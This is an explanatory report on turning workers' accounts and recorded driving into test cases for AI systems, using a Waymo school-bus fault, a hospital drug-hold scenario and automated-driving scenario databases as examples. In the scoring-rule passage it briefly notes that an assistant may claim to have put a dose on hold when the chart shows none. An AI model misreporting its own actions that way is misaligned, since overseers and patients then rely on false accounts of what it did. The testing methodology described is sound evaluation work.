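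The video also shows why a tester should look at the whole sequence of events. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for this bus. Four other vehicles drove past. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus, followed by one more vehicle. A test of the software alone could count the car's behavior before the wrong answer as a success. A better test would include the assistant and check what the car does when the answer contradicts its camera footage.

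The original fault was different, and no bus driver could have predicted it. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA, Waymo said its cars already had a feature to avoid getting in the way of buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do, and some cars began to conclude that they were blocking the school bus and drove on to get out of its way. A school bus driver could still have supplied the test case years earlier, which is that the car should stay put until the lights are off and the arm is in. A developer has to rerun such a case on every release, because a pass in July would not have shown whether the August software would also pass.

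Waymo reported that its fix passed validation before being sent to the cars, but didn't describe the test cases it used. NHTSA asked for every test and simulation connected with the problem, including planned ones, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The recall report doesn't show whether Waymo turned the Austin incidents into test cases. They would be good material because each is a real stop on a known street, and the law specifies what the car should have done.

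### Why counts of reports are not rates

NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026 that covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents came after the November 2025 update, but the count alone can't show that the fix made no difference.

The faulty software was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 35 more school weeks passed before the new inquiry. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first period and 40 in the second. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly number would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.1. If Waymo's cars also met more school buses in the second period, the risk at each stop would have fallen even more than the weekly number. NHTSA would still have good reason to ask what went wrong,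 because a complete fix would have brought the number close to zero.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the actual totals as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Citations are a poor measure too, because they depend on whether somebody writes the ticket.

Calculating a failure rate requires counting opportunities as well as failures. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Stop-arm cameras can't supply that number because they record only the vehicles that fail to stop. NHTSA also told Waymo to count multiple reports of the same incident separately, which makes sense for finding out who complained but would inflate any rate calculated from those reports.

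The fire department's 55 reports have the same problems. Some describe the same event twice, as with the hose drill. Mission Local notes that crews wrote most of them after the start of May 2023 and links this to the companies' growing activity. But on April 26, a chief said that many incidents were going unreported and that battalion chiefs were being told to make sure crews wrote them up. More cars and more diligent crews would both have produced more reports, and there is no way to tell from the reports how much each contributed.

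## Turning a worker's account into a test case

Whether a story comes from an interview or a written report, it covers what one person did on one occasion. Suppose a ward nurse tells an interviewer:

> We had two Mrs. Morgans, bed 6 and bed 14, both on a blood thinner. Pharmacy sent a message to hold Mrs. Morgan's dose that evening, but it didn't say which one. I'd have guessed bed 6, because they'd called about her the day before. I rang them and got the hospital number, and it was bed 14.

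A new colleague could learn from the nurse's account, but it isn't yet a test case. Suppose the hospital wants to test an AI assistant that reads the ward's messages and acts on them. A test case for the assistant needs five parts, and the nurse has supplied only some of them.

| Part | What the nurse supplied | What the tester adds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Two Mrs. Morgans on a blood thinner | Both charts, with first names, dates of birth, hospital numbers, dose times and yesterday's note from pharmacy |
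| What the system can see and do | Nothing | It can read charts and messages, write to pharmacy, alert the nurse and put a dose on hold. It can't make phone calls. |
| Unusual event | A message that names only "Mrs. Morgan" | The exact wording and time of the message |
| Acceptable and unacceptable responses | One good response, calling pharmacy | Other good responses, and the bad ones |
| Scoring rule | Nothing | What counts as a pass, and how to check it |

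*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) defines a test case for automated driving as at least one concrete scenario plus one or more criteria for judging the result. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) summarizes the longer list in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. That list includes the inputs in time order and the expected behavior with its acceptable variations. Time order matters on the ward because pharmacy's answer should arrive only if the assistant asks for it, so the tester also has to script the pharmacist's part.

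Testers can easily forget to give the system the information the worker had. The nurse knew about both women from walking past their beds, but a system given only one chart could not notice the problem. Anthropic describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, a suite of computer tasks. A task could require a script without specifying where to save it, and an agent that saved it somewhere unexpected would then fail. Anthropic advises testers to write a reference solution for each test, which is a response they know passes. If a leading model fails a test in all of many attempts, the test is probably broken.

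The nurse's phone call is one of several acceptable responses; the assistant could also write to pharmacy or ask the nurse to call. The tester should ask the nurse what else would have been fine and what would have been alarming. Even then, the assistant may respond in a way neither of them anticipated. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, and failed the test as written.

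The scoring rule should rely on the chart, because an assistant may report that it has put a dose on hold when the chart shows no hold. As with the past-due invoice in Suchman's office, the tester also has to check that the assistant didn't reach the right result by luck, here by guessing bed 14.

### From the nurse's words to fixed values

A nurse can easily check a test case described in words, but a computer needs exact values to run it. Menzel and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig faced the same problem in automated driving and proposed three levels of description.

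A functional scenario describes the situation in words, using an agreed vocabulary, for example a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, on a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range, such as the width of the lane, the radius of the curve and the position of each vehicle. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck is farther along the lane than the car. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, and only concrete scenarios can become test cases directly.

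Researchers still use these levels. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes a level added later, the "abstract" scenario, which puts the functional description into a formal, machine-readable language. A tester with one ward case does not need it.

The nurse's story could become this functional scenario: "Two or more patients on a ward share a surname. Pharmacy asks the ward to hold a drug for one of them, and the message may not make clear which." The nurse should read this and confirm that it still describes the problem. The logical scenario then gives the ranges:

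| What can vary | Range |
|---|---|
| Patients with the surname | 2 or 3 |
| How many of them take the drug | 1, up to all of them |
| What the message contains | Surname only, surname and first name, or surname and hospital number |
| Time until the next dose | 5 minutes to 12 hours |
| Pharmacy's reply to a question | After 1 to 60 minutes, or none that evening |

Even with only four dose times and three kinds of reply, these ranges give 180 combinations. Menzel and colleagues cite a proposal to group values that should lead to the same behavior, test the values at the edges of each group, and combine them systematically. They add that this doesn't establish how much testing is enough. The nurse's answers to "what if" questions show where the edges are. If the nurse would wait for a written reply with 90 minutes to spare but not with ten, the tester needs a test on each side of the point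 where the nurse's answer changes.

In each of the three tests below, both patients take the drug, both doses are due at 6:00 p.m., and bed 6's chart contains yesterday's note from pharmacy.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message identifies the patient by | Surname only | Surname and hospital number (bed 14) | Surname only |
| Message arrives | 4:30 p.m. | 4:30 p.m. | 5:50 p.m. |
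| Pharmacy's reply, if asked | Bed 14's hospital number, after 5 minutes | Bed 14's hospital number, after 5 minutes | None before 6:30 p.m. |
| Right response | Find out which patient, then hold bed 14's dose | Hold bed 14's dose | Warn the nurse at once |

A rubric is a list of written criteria by which a person or a program scores a response. A short one for these tests might read:

1. The assistant puts no dose on hold until it has the patient's hospital number.
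2. In tests 1 and 2, bed 14's dose is on hold at 6:00 p.m. and bed 6's is not.
3. In test 2, the assistant doesn't ask anyone which patient pharmacy meant.
4. In test 3, the nurse has an alert by 5:55 p.m. that names both patients and explains that the message could mean either.

A run passes if it meets every criterion that applies. A program can check the first two criteria against the chart's log, but a person or a language model has to read the messages to check the others. Test 2 catches an assistant that questions every message. This follows Anthropic's advice to test both where a behavior should occur and where it shouldn't.

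The tester should also run each test several times, because the same system can respond differently on each attempt. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. For a system used on a ward, the tester should surely report the rate of repeated success rather than the single-attempt rate.

### Three proposals for recording the process

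A finished test suite rarely shows who supplied the cases or what the testers changed. Three recent proposals would have testers write this down.

In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, use a one-page worksheet to ask experts about a use for AI. The worksheet covers the use's purpose, sector, users and others affected, intended outcomes, likely benefits and harms, and measures of success. The team discussed it with 17 experts from American financial services, in meetings that typically lasted an hour, and collected six uses, such as drafting credit memos and supporting call center staff.

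A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps. It wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a short narrative and an objective for the people attacking the system. Two researchers checked all of the output after each step.

This is a clear record of how the scenarios came about, but the process is unlikely to find rare cases. The researchers asked the experts for their "top" uses, and the experts mostly chose those that promised large gains in productivity or efficiency. In one resulting scenario, "Transaction dispute resolution", AI helps call center staff resolve disputes and chargebacks. That describes part of a job, so a tester would still have to ask the staff about a dispute that didn't fit the procedure. Each scenario has twelve parts, but none of them lists acceptable responses.

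Choong and colleagues offer a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but they have not formally tested it with experts. The rubric may need another edit, because its questions for judging the attackers' objective repeat two of its questions for judging the use case.

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) start with the concerns of managers, users and others whom an AI system affects in a workplace. Evaluators collect these concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents, and turn each one into something they can observe. For example, "Is this tool creating rework for my staff?" becomes a question about productivity. They also write a "Context Brief" that covers the workflow, the time pressures, the decision points and what remains uncertain.

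Before the interviews, language models can summarize policies and logs, pick out edge cases and suggest topics. Holmes and colleagues also allow them as a lightweight substitute for interviews when contact with staff is limited, but warn that researchers usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to staff directly. In the Morgan case, a model could find the hospital's rule on identifying patients, but probably not the nurse's habit of distrusting the obvious guess.

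Context specification is also the first of six stages in the framework presented in *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027). The later stages are planning, running the tests, analysis, explaining the results and monitoring the system in use. Besides answering questions at the start, workers try the system and explain how its behavior fits their own goals and constraints, and the evaluators compare these accounts with records of the sessions. Language models help review documents, and automated tests can run alongside the human trials. The framework's definition of an evaluation scenario comes close to a full test case, with an initial state, inputs, triggering events and expected behavior.

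Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the full process is slow and expensive, and may be more than many individual teams can manage. A hospital that wants thirty good test cases could use only the Context Brief.

None of the three proposals comes with evidence that it produces better tests. Choong and colleagues carried out their process but didn't compare its scenarios with any produced another way. Holmes and colleagues illustrate theirs with an invented railway company hiring controllers, and Schwartz and colleagues use a classroom as an illustration. The case for these methods is that other people can see what the testers did and dispute it.

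A more direct precedent comes from medical education, where educators used a method close to Flanagan's critical incident technique to write questions for an admission test. *Situational judgment test as an additional tool in a medical admission test* describes how students in Graz, Austria, recounted situations in which somebody had behaved especially well or badly. Experts grouped the stories, chose representative ones and edited them into test questions, and teaching staff added more possible responses.

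### When practitioners disagree

Criterion 1 fails an assistant that puts both doses on hold in test 3. Suppose the tester shows that test to ten nurses. Six want the assistant to raise the alarm and leave the doses alone. The other four want it to hold both doses until pharmacy answers, because a late dose worries them less than a wrong one. The tester has several options:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
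| Add details and ask again | More interviews, and a narrower test |
| Accept both responses | A more lenient test |
| Give partial credit according to the nurses' votes | A larger panel, and a score that is harder to interpret |
| Let a senior clinician decide | A test of one person's opinion |
| Drop the test | One fewer difficult case |

Adding details is worth trying first, since the nurses may be imagining different drugs, but it often won't be enough. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes doctors' judgments in HealthBench, a suite of health conversations from OpenAI. Uncertainty that more information could remove doubled the odds of disagreement, but each identified cause explained only about 3% of the variation. About 82% was specific to the individual case. A tester therefore can't predict from the topic which cases practitioners will disagree on and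 has to ask them about each one.

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how medical educators give partial credit. Each panel member answers alone, under the same conditions as the examinees. An answer's credit is the number of members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. In test 3, raising the alarm would earn 6/6, or 1, and holding both doses would earn 4/6, or 0.67.

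They recommend 10 to 20 panel members. In their experience, questions that somewhat divide the panel separate experienced doctors from beginners better than unanimous ones do, although too much disagreement is just noise. Giving credit according to the panel's votes suits an exam, where the total matters, but is less suitable for a safety test, because an answer that one panel member chose by mistake still earns some credit. Dangerous responses should score zero however many votes they get.

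Dropping every disputed case can shrink a test suite quickly. *Surgical Professionalism* (Soeselo, Yolanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for trainee surgeons in Indonesia. Seven surgeons wrote 62 scenarios, editing reduced these to 49, and a panel of ten experts left 26. The reasons for the last cut included lack of consensus, overlapping content and inconsistent ratings. The team required at least 70% agreement on the answers, so a response that six in ten nurses supported would not have qualified.

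Accepting both responses seems best for test 3. The test can still fail an assistant that picks one patient or stays silent, as all ten nurses would. Criterion 1 would need an exception for holding both doses.

The nurse who told the story shouldn't set the answer alone, since people tend to think that what they did was right. *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre* describes a selection test for doctors in which experts who had not written the questions set the answers. A tester can do the same by asking nurses who haven't heard how the story ended.

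### When custom breaks the written policy

Suppose the hospital's policy allows only a doctor to put a dose on hold. On this ward, the nurses do it when the pharmacy tells them to, and a doctor signs an hour later. Tests 1 and 2 would then reward the assistant for breaking that policy.

If the tester scores by the written policy, the assistant fails for doing what the whole ward does. It might also pass even though a harmful dose goes ahead because no doctor has answered. If the tester scores by custom, the hospital is approving a practice that its own rules forbid. That practice may also be safe only because an experienced nurse notices when a pharmacy request looks wrong.

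Sometimes one response satisfies both. For example, the assistant could prepare the hold, ask the doctor to confirm it, and copy the nurse. But this adds a step to a busy shift and doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the doctor doesn't reply.

The tester can also ask whoever is responsible for the policy to settle the matter. That takes time, and it may get the nurse into trouble. Managers might ban a custom that works, and the ward's staff would then tell the next interviewer less. The tester should at least describe the custom without naming the ward.

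If nobody will decide between the written policy and a ward's custom, the tester should probably record the conflict beside the test and score by the policy, since an assistant may work on forty wards at once, including some where the custom doesn't exist. Whichever rule the tester chooses has to appear in the assistant's instructions, because the assistant can't follow a custom it hasn't been told about.

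### When the difficult detail identifies someone

Replacing the names with "Patient A" and "Patient B", the usual way to anonymize a record, would ruin the Morgan case because the names would no longer be easy to confuse.

The tester can replace the details while keeping the relationships between them. For example, the tester gives both women the same new surname and moves both dates of birth by the same number of days. Someone has to know which similarities mattered, because changing "Joan" and "Joanne" to "Ruth" and "Alice" unintentionally makes the test easier. The method also fails if the case itself is recognizable, such as a rare disease in a small town.

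Writing new charts from the functional scenario gives better protection, but invented charts tend to be tidy. The tester might not think to include yesterday's pharmacy note, which makes bed 6 such a tempting guess.

A hospital can instead keep the real records and run the test on its own computers. This preserves everything that made the case difficult, but the hospital needs permission to use the records, and outsiders can't inspect or repeat the test. Choong and colleagues suggest that organizations with sensitive data could still share their general approach and scenarios.

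The remaining option is to remove the detail and accept an easier test. Choong and colleagues warn that models trained on overly simple or sanitized data can behave poorly in real use. Similarly, a system may pass a sanitized test and then fail on the ward. The tester should record what was removed and ask a nurse who has permission to see both versions whether the altered one is still hard.

The worker needs protection too. If only two nurses were on duty that evening, the date is enough to identify the one who ignored the policy. The test doesn't need the real date, so the tester should change it.

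### Recording frequency and severity separately

A suite made of rare cases doesn't measure average performance. Suppose the accounts office, where unusual invoices make up 2% of the total, is choosing between two AI assistants, and a mistake costs $5 to fix on an ordinary invoice and $50 on an unusual one.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices handled correctly | 99% | 97% |
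| Unusual invoices handled correctly | 60% | 90% |
| All invoices handled correctly | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| Mistakes per 100,000 invoices | 1,780 | 3,140 |
| Cost of those mistakes | $44,900 | $24,700 |

A would score about 60% on a suite of unusual invoices, but its error rate across all invoices is lower than 40%, and it makes fewer mistakes than B. B's mistakes cost less in total, though, so B is the better choice if the cost figures are right. To work this out, the office needs to know how often each kind of invoice occurs, how often each assistant passes, and how much harm each mistake does.

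Menzel and colleagues explain that automotive engineers using ISO 26262 rate a hazardous scenario separately for exposure (how often the situation occurs), severity, and controllability (whether the driver or others could still prevent harm). *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) treats miles driven on the road as a random series of concrete scenarios, drawn according to how often each occurs in use. Tests chosen for being unusual are not drawn this way, so anyone who wants an average for real use has to weight the results afterward by how often each scenario occurs.

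For the Morgan case, the tester could store the frequency in a separate file, with its source and the place it applies to. A count from the ward's messages is good evidence, while a report that three of ten nurses remember one this year is much weaker. If nobody knows the frequency, the tester should record that. If the suite moves to a hospital in Seoul, where shared surnames are common, the tester changes the frequency and can keep the test's structure.

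Severity depends more on the wrong response than on the case. An unnecessary question to pharmacy wastes a few minutes, while holding the wrong patient's blood thinner could injure two people, one who misses a dose and one who gets a dose that pharmacy wanted to stop. A nurse who checks the chart before the evening round might still catch the error, so the tester should record that chance too.

The three Morgan tests also describe one kind of case. If the tester counts them separately, a story with ten variants will count ten times as much as a story with one. It is better to average the results across variants first, then weight that average by how often that kind of case occurs.

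Even an unweighted pass rate means little unless the reader knows why the testers built the suite. A score of 60% would be normal in a suite for improving an agent, which Anthropic recommends starting with tasks the agent mostly fails. The same score would be alarming in a suite for catching new faults, where Anthropic recommends a pass rate close to 100%.

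## Scenario databases for automated driving

Developers of automated vehicles can start from large databases of scenarios, some of which competing companies share, while a hospital or an accounts office that wants test cases mostly has to create them from scratch.

Developers rely on scenarios because driving around and counting crashes takes too long. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick says in an interview, *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023), that it would take more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, and at that rate it would take them more than a century. Counting only minor collisions would require fewer miles, because they happen far more often than deaths. But every software update can change how a car behaves, as the August 2025 release did around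 school buses, so miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the car after it. With a scenario, the developer can rerun the same difficult half-minute of driving on every release, in a simulator or on a test track.

Scenario tests include only situations that somebody recorded or thought of. A vehicle can still meet a scenario for the first time after millions of kilometers, according to de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. They work on StreetWise, the scenario database of the Dutch research organization TNO.

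### What a database entry holds

A StreetWise entry starts as a recording from a vehicle's sensors. TNO takes a list of the objects around the vehicle, with each object's type, such as pedestrian or truck, and its position, speed and heading over time. The list takes up about a hundredth of the space of the raw video, which TNO doesn't need. TNO adds the road layout from a map and can look up the weather in meteorological records.

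Software then divides the recording into activities, such as "changing lane" or "decelerating", and combines related activities into scenarios. Scenarios can overlap. If another car overtakes the recording vehicle in a tunnel, the database gets five scenarios, including being overtaken, driving through a tunnel and having a car cut in ahead. For each scenario, the database stores key numbers, such as the highest sideways speed during a lane change, and a set of tags. The tags form trees. For example, "driving forward" branches into "decelerating", "keeping speed" and "accelerating". A scenario category is defined by a list of tags and includes every scenario that has all of them.

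Because an entry contains no video, companies can share it without giving away much about their vehicles or the people they passed. But reducing a case to measurements can remove what made it difficult. A flagger at a red light becomes a pedestrian who stands in the road and hardly moves, because none of the measurements that de Gelder and colleagues list would record the flagger's wave. An entry also isn't yet a test case, because it describes what happened on the road but not what the car under test should do.

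### Choosing entries for an operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. A developer whose shuttle runs only in daylight on city streets would search a database for entries tagged with those conditions. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a common vocabulary for describing such conditions, with terms for junctions, temporary structures, weather, lighting and other road users.

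De Gelder and colleagues distinguish this domain from the one in which the vehicle actually drives. Suppose the shuttle's developer assumed dry roads, but the route includes an underpass that floods. A search by design domain won't find the flood because it is outside that domain. The shuttle will still encounter it. A local bus driver could tell the developer about the underpass before the first test.

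The next step is to work out how much each category of scenario contributes to the danger. De Gelder and colleagues define the risk of a category C as

Risk(C) = E[n_C] × ∫ p(I(S)) R(S) p(S | S ∈ C) dS.

E[n_C] is the expected number of times per hour that a vehicle meets a scenario from the category. R(S) is 1 if the simulated car crashes in scenario S and 0 if it doesn't, and p(I(S)) is the chance that the crash injures somebody. The last term is the likelihood of each version of the scenario within its category. The integral sums over all the versions, from gentle cut-ins to violent ones.

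Suppose, with made-up numbers, that another car cuts in front of an automated car once every two hours, the automated car crashes in one cut-in out of 10,000, and one crash in five injures someone. The risk is 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.2, or one injury per 100,000 hours. Suppose the automated car also meets a flagger once every 500 hours and crashes in one encounter out of 20, with the same chance of injury. That risk is 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one injury per 50,000 hours. Flagger encounters are 250 times rarer than cut-ins but cause twice as many injuries.

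Testers can also use the same statistics to exclude rare cases. A UN rule for automated lane keeping bars the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To make "foreseeable" measurable, de Gelder and colleagues propose a threshold in occurrences per hour. If cars cut in twice an hour and the threshold is once in 10,000 hours, the tests must cover all but the most extreme one in 20,000 cut-ins.

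Under that threshold, a kind of event that happens once in 20,000 hours of driving would not count as foreseeable. But fifty bus drivers who each drive 1,500 hours a year would together meet it nearly four times a year, and would probably consider it foreseeable. A regulator who uses such a threshold should also ask drivers which events they expect to meet.

### Recorded driving and supplied knowledge

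StreetWise depends mainly on recorded driving. TNO knows how many hours it recorded, so it can estimate how often a scenario occurs, which neither interviews nor incident reports can establish. In July 2024 its software could automatically recognize scenarios from "dozens" of categories, which covered most of what happens on motorways but less of what happens in cities. For airport service roads, TNO mostly had descriptions of categories that the software couldn't yet recognize.

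TNO gives each category a maturity level from 1 to 5. At level 1, someone on the team has thought of the category or noticed an example, perhaps while commuting. At level 2, the category has a description with a diagram and at least one video. Level 3 requires a rule that software can use to find examples. Level 4 requires many examples and initial statistics, and level 5 requires accurate statistics and a definition that has long been stable.

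A bus driver's story about a flagger would enter at level 1. TNO doesn't know how many categories are at that level because it has no official documents for them. Interview notes would be an easy way to fill that gap, and a tester who has the notes can write a test case without waiting for level 5.

Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick runs with the company Deepen AI, depends more on analysis by people. In January 2023 it held more than 250,000 scenarios, and more than 500 organizations had enrolled. Khastgir told James that some scenarios come from accident databases, insurance claims and road data. Others come from studying an automated system's design to work out how it could fail. Organizations get into the restricted part of the database with credits, which they can't buy and must earn by contributing scenarios. Unusual scenarios earn more credits.

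Rewarding unusual scenarios should bring in rare cases that a company would otherwise keep to itself. But the knowledge Khastgir describes is mostly about the machine. An engineer asking how a camera could fail will think of low sun and dirt on the lens, but probably not of a flagger waving at the next lane. Accident and insurance records don't help either, because they leave out the cases drivers handled well.

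The figure of 250,000 is a poor measure of how many kinds of situation the database contains. Thousands of its entries could all be cut-ins. Its scenarios also have ranges instead of fixed values, so one entry can produce thousands of tests. Khastgir says that having a lot of content shouldn't be the aim, and that the biggest challenge is making sure the scenarios are complete for a given operational design domain.

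Both databases are hybrids. Safety Pool also uses road recordings, and TNO recommends adding expert knowledge, especially for events too rare to measure.

### From six million miles to 4,021 clips

In October 2025 Waymo's researchers described how they search recorded driving for rare events. The company's software had already labeled its driving logs with objects, their movements and features of the map. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, wrote rules that search these labels, and used Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects. Human reviewers then removed clips that weren't really long-tail. In a trial on recent logs, the numbers came out as follows:

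| Stage | Miles left | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the rules and the model | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| After human review, which kept about 30% | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

The dataset Waymo released is separate from this trial. It has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each in 11 clusters, such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and special vehicles. The largest are intersections, debris on the road and pedestrians. The 0.03% covers all the clusters together, so any one kind of event is rarer still.

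The drop to 6,888 miles is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' view that the search is highly effective, because picking 6,888 miles at random would produce the same drop. The human review is better evidence, since reviewers would surely have kept far less than 30% of a random selection. But the review doesn't measure how much the search missed. That would require watching a sample of the other 6.38 million miles, which Xu and colleagues don't report doing. If one rejected mile in 10,000 was long-tail, the search missed about 640 miles and found roughly three-quarters of the long-tail total, but if it was one in 1,000, the search missed about 6,400 miles and found only a quarter.

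The rules give some idea of what they would miss. Read literally, several of them stop just short of cases that have caused trouble on real streets or could easily do so:

| What the rule looks for | A similar case outside the rule |
|---|---|
| People in uniform directing traffic | A bystander directing traffic at a dark junction |
| A change of route because construction has closed a road | A street closed with caution tape after a fire |
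| Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over | A school bus with its stop arm out |

The model's search or the cluster for "others" could still have caught some of these. But a rule can find only what its author thought of and what the software that labeled the logs recognized. If the software didn't detect the flagger's uniform, the first rule won't find the flagger.

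Interviews could suggest other search rules. The bus driver who went through the red light looked at the front wheels of a truck on the cross street. A tester could therefore search for every place where a vehicle enters a junction on red while the cross traffic has a green light and stands still. This search needs only positions, speeds and the state of the lights, so it would work even if the cameras missed the uniform and the wave. It would also find police escorts, funeral processions and broken signals. Some of those might be new to the tester, who could then ask drivers how they handle them.

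### Scoring a drive against rated paths

Waymo's dataset also includes people's ratings of three possible paths for each clip, which Xu and colleagues collected to judge systems' responses. The usual method measures how far a system's planned path is from the path the recorded vehicle took, which penalizes a system for choosing another good option.

A labeler finds the earliest moment when the problem is visible and the recorded vehicle has begun to react. Software proposes up to 64 paths from that moment and narrows them to about a dozen. The labeler picks three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. The best path must have at least 6 points.

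The score then depends on where the system would be after three and five seconds. Around each rated path there is a zone that allows more error lengthwise than sideways and grows with speed. A plan inside the zone earns the path's full rating r. Outside it, the score is

r × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the error divided by the size of the zone, in whichever direction is worse. The system gets the best score that any of the three paths gives it at each time, averaged over the two times, and never less than 4.

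Suppose a car is standing at a red light while a flagger faces the other way, and the best path, rated 10, has the car still waiting after three seconds. For a car starting from rest, the zone at three seconds extends two meters lengthwise. A system that has crept forward three meters by then has d = 1.5 and scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. If it is back inside the zone at five seconds, it scores 10 then and averages 6.6, assuming that neither of the other paths is close.

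This method sensibly allows for more than one good answer, but some of its details should concern a safety tester. A path whose only fault is a near miss loses two points and still scores 8. A system that plans to drive into the road crew gets a 4, the same score as one that chooses a good fourth option that nobody rated. The labeling instructions also depend on the recorded vehicle having reacted, so if it drove past the flagger without slowing, the labeler has no reaction to look for.

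In 2025 the highest score among systems with published details was 7.99. The scene doesn't respond to the system's actions, so the test can't show whether a car would edge forward and then stop again when it saw the flagger turn. Xu and colleagues chose this setup because realistic simulation of the sensors would have cost too much. They call the raters experts but don't say whether any of them drove for a living.

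### Eighty situations from memory

For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026), annotators listed about 80 types of unusual situations "based on their driving experience". The researchers dropped the types that their simulator couldn't represent well, which left more than 50. Annotators then wrote instructions for the people and vehicles in each type, placed them in several real street scenes, and watched the simulations to check that they behaved as intended. This produced more than 230 scenarios.

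So up to 30 types, more than a third of the list, may be missing because of the simulator. Gu and colleagues give the examples of snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. These cases depend on how the road looks, but the simulator is built to show how people and vehicles behave. Potholes are probably a significant part of a bus driver's job. Waymo's rules search its recordings for debris and badly damaged roads, so the recordings cover both.

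The cases that survive can also lose part of the original task. In one type, traffic police direct vehicles to stop, much as the flagger did. But the simulator gives the automated car a short description of what each person is doing, such as "waving to stop a car", so the test checks only whether the car obeys. The car doesn't have to notice the wave or work out whom it is for, which is most of what the bus driver did in those three or four seconds.

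A language model simulates the people in the scene. For ten types where software could check their behavior, they did what the scenario required in 89% of runs. In the other 11%, the car faced a different situation from the one the annotators intended, so a tester should check how the simulated people behaved before attributing a failure to the car.

Gu and colleagues don't say how many annotators there were, how long they had been driving, or whether any drove professionally. "Driving experience" could describe a bus driver of twenty years or someone who drives only on weekends. The list is as varied as one would hope from people who drive, and includes a pedestrian chasing a hat, a rider dragging a dead e-scooter into the lane, and workers moving cones. It is good evidence that people can quickly name dozens of situations for a test, but it doesn't show what practitioners in particular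 would add. Nobody compared the list with one from bus drivers or with recorded traffic.

Some of the situations, such as people drying crops on half the road, are routine only in certain places, and some of the expected responses are also local. The suite rewards a car for honking to get past residents dancing in the road but penalizes it for honking at religious pilgrims. Drivers in another city might well object to honking at the dancers, so a tester who borrows such a scenario should ask drivers there how the car should respond.

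### The European framework and the UN rules

No single database covers every road, so the European research project SUNRISE built a way to search several at once. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a "federation layer" that gives users one point of access to databases with different formats. A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover an operational design domain, along with a record of each search so that others can repeat it.

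SUNRISE also produced a procedure for the whole assessment. The tester defines the operational design domain, the required behavior and the amount of testing needed, then retrieves scenarios and gives them exact values. The tester then assigns each scenario to a simulator, a track or a road, runs the tests, and judges whether the results support a claim of safety.

Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, tried this on a truck that backs its trailer up to a loading dock by itself. They used a stand-in for the scenario database, so their study doesn't show how well the real search works. But they made good use of practitioners by talking to truck drivers before setting figures for what users need, such as a speed of 3 km/h and a final position within 20 centimeters. The drivers' knowledge went into the scoring rule,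 where a tester without experience of loading docks would have had to guess.

SUNRISE, which has no legal force, puts into practice a method from the UN's vehicle standards forum. The method combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use. Skoglund and colleagues complain that it gives little practical guidance on what counts as passing or which tests to run where.

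On June 24, 2026, the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which include a shared way of validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on July 30 giving countries six months to object to the regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. Countries that object won't be bound by it.

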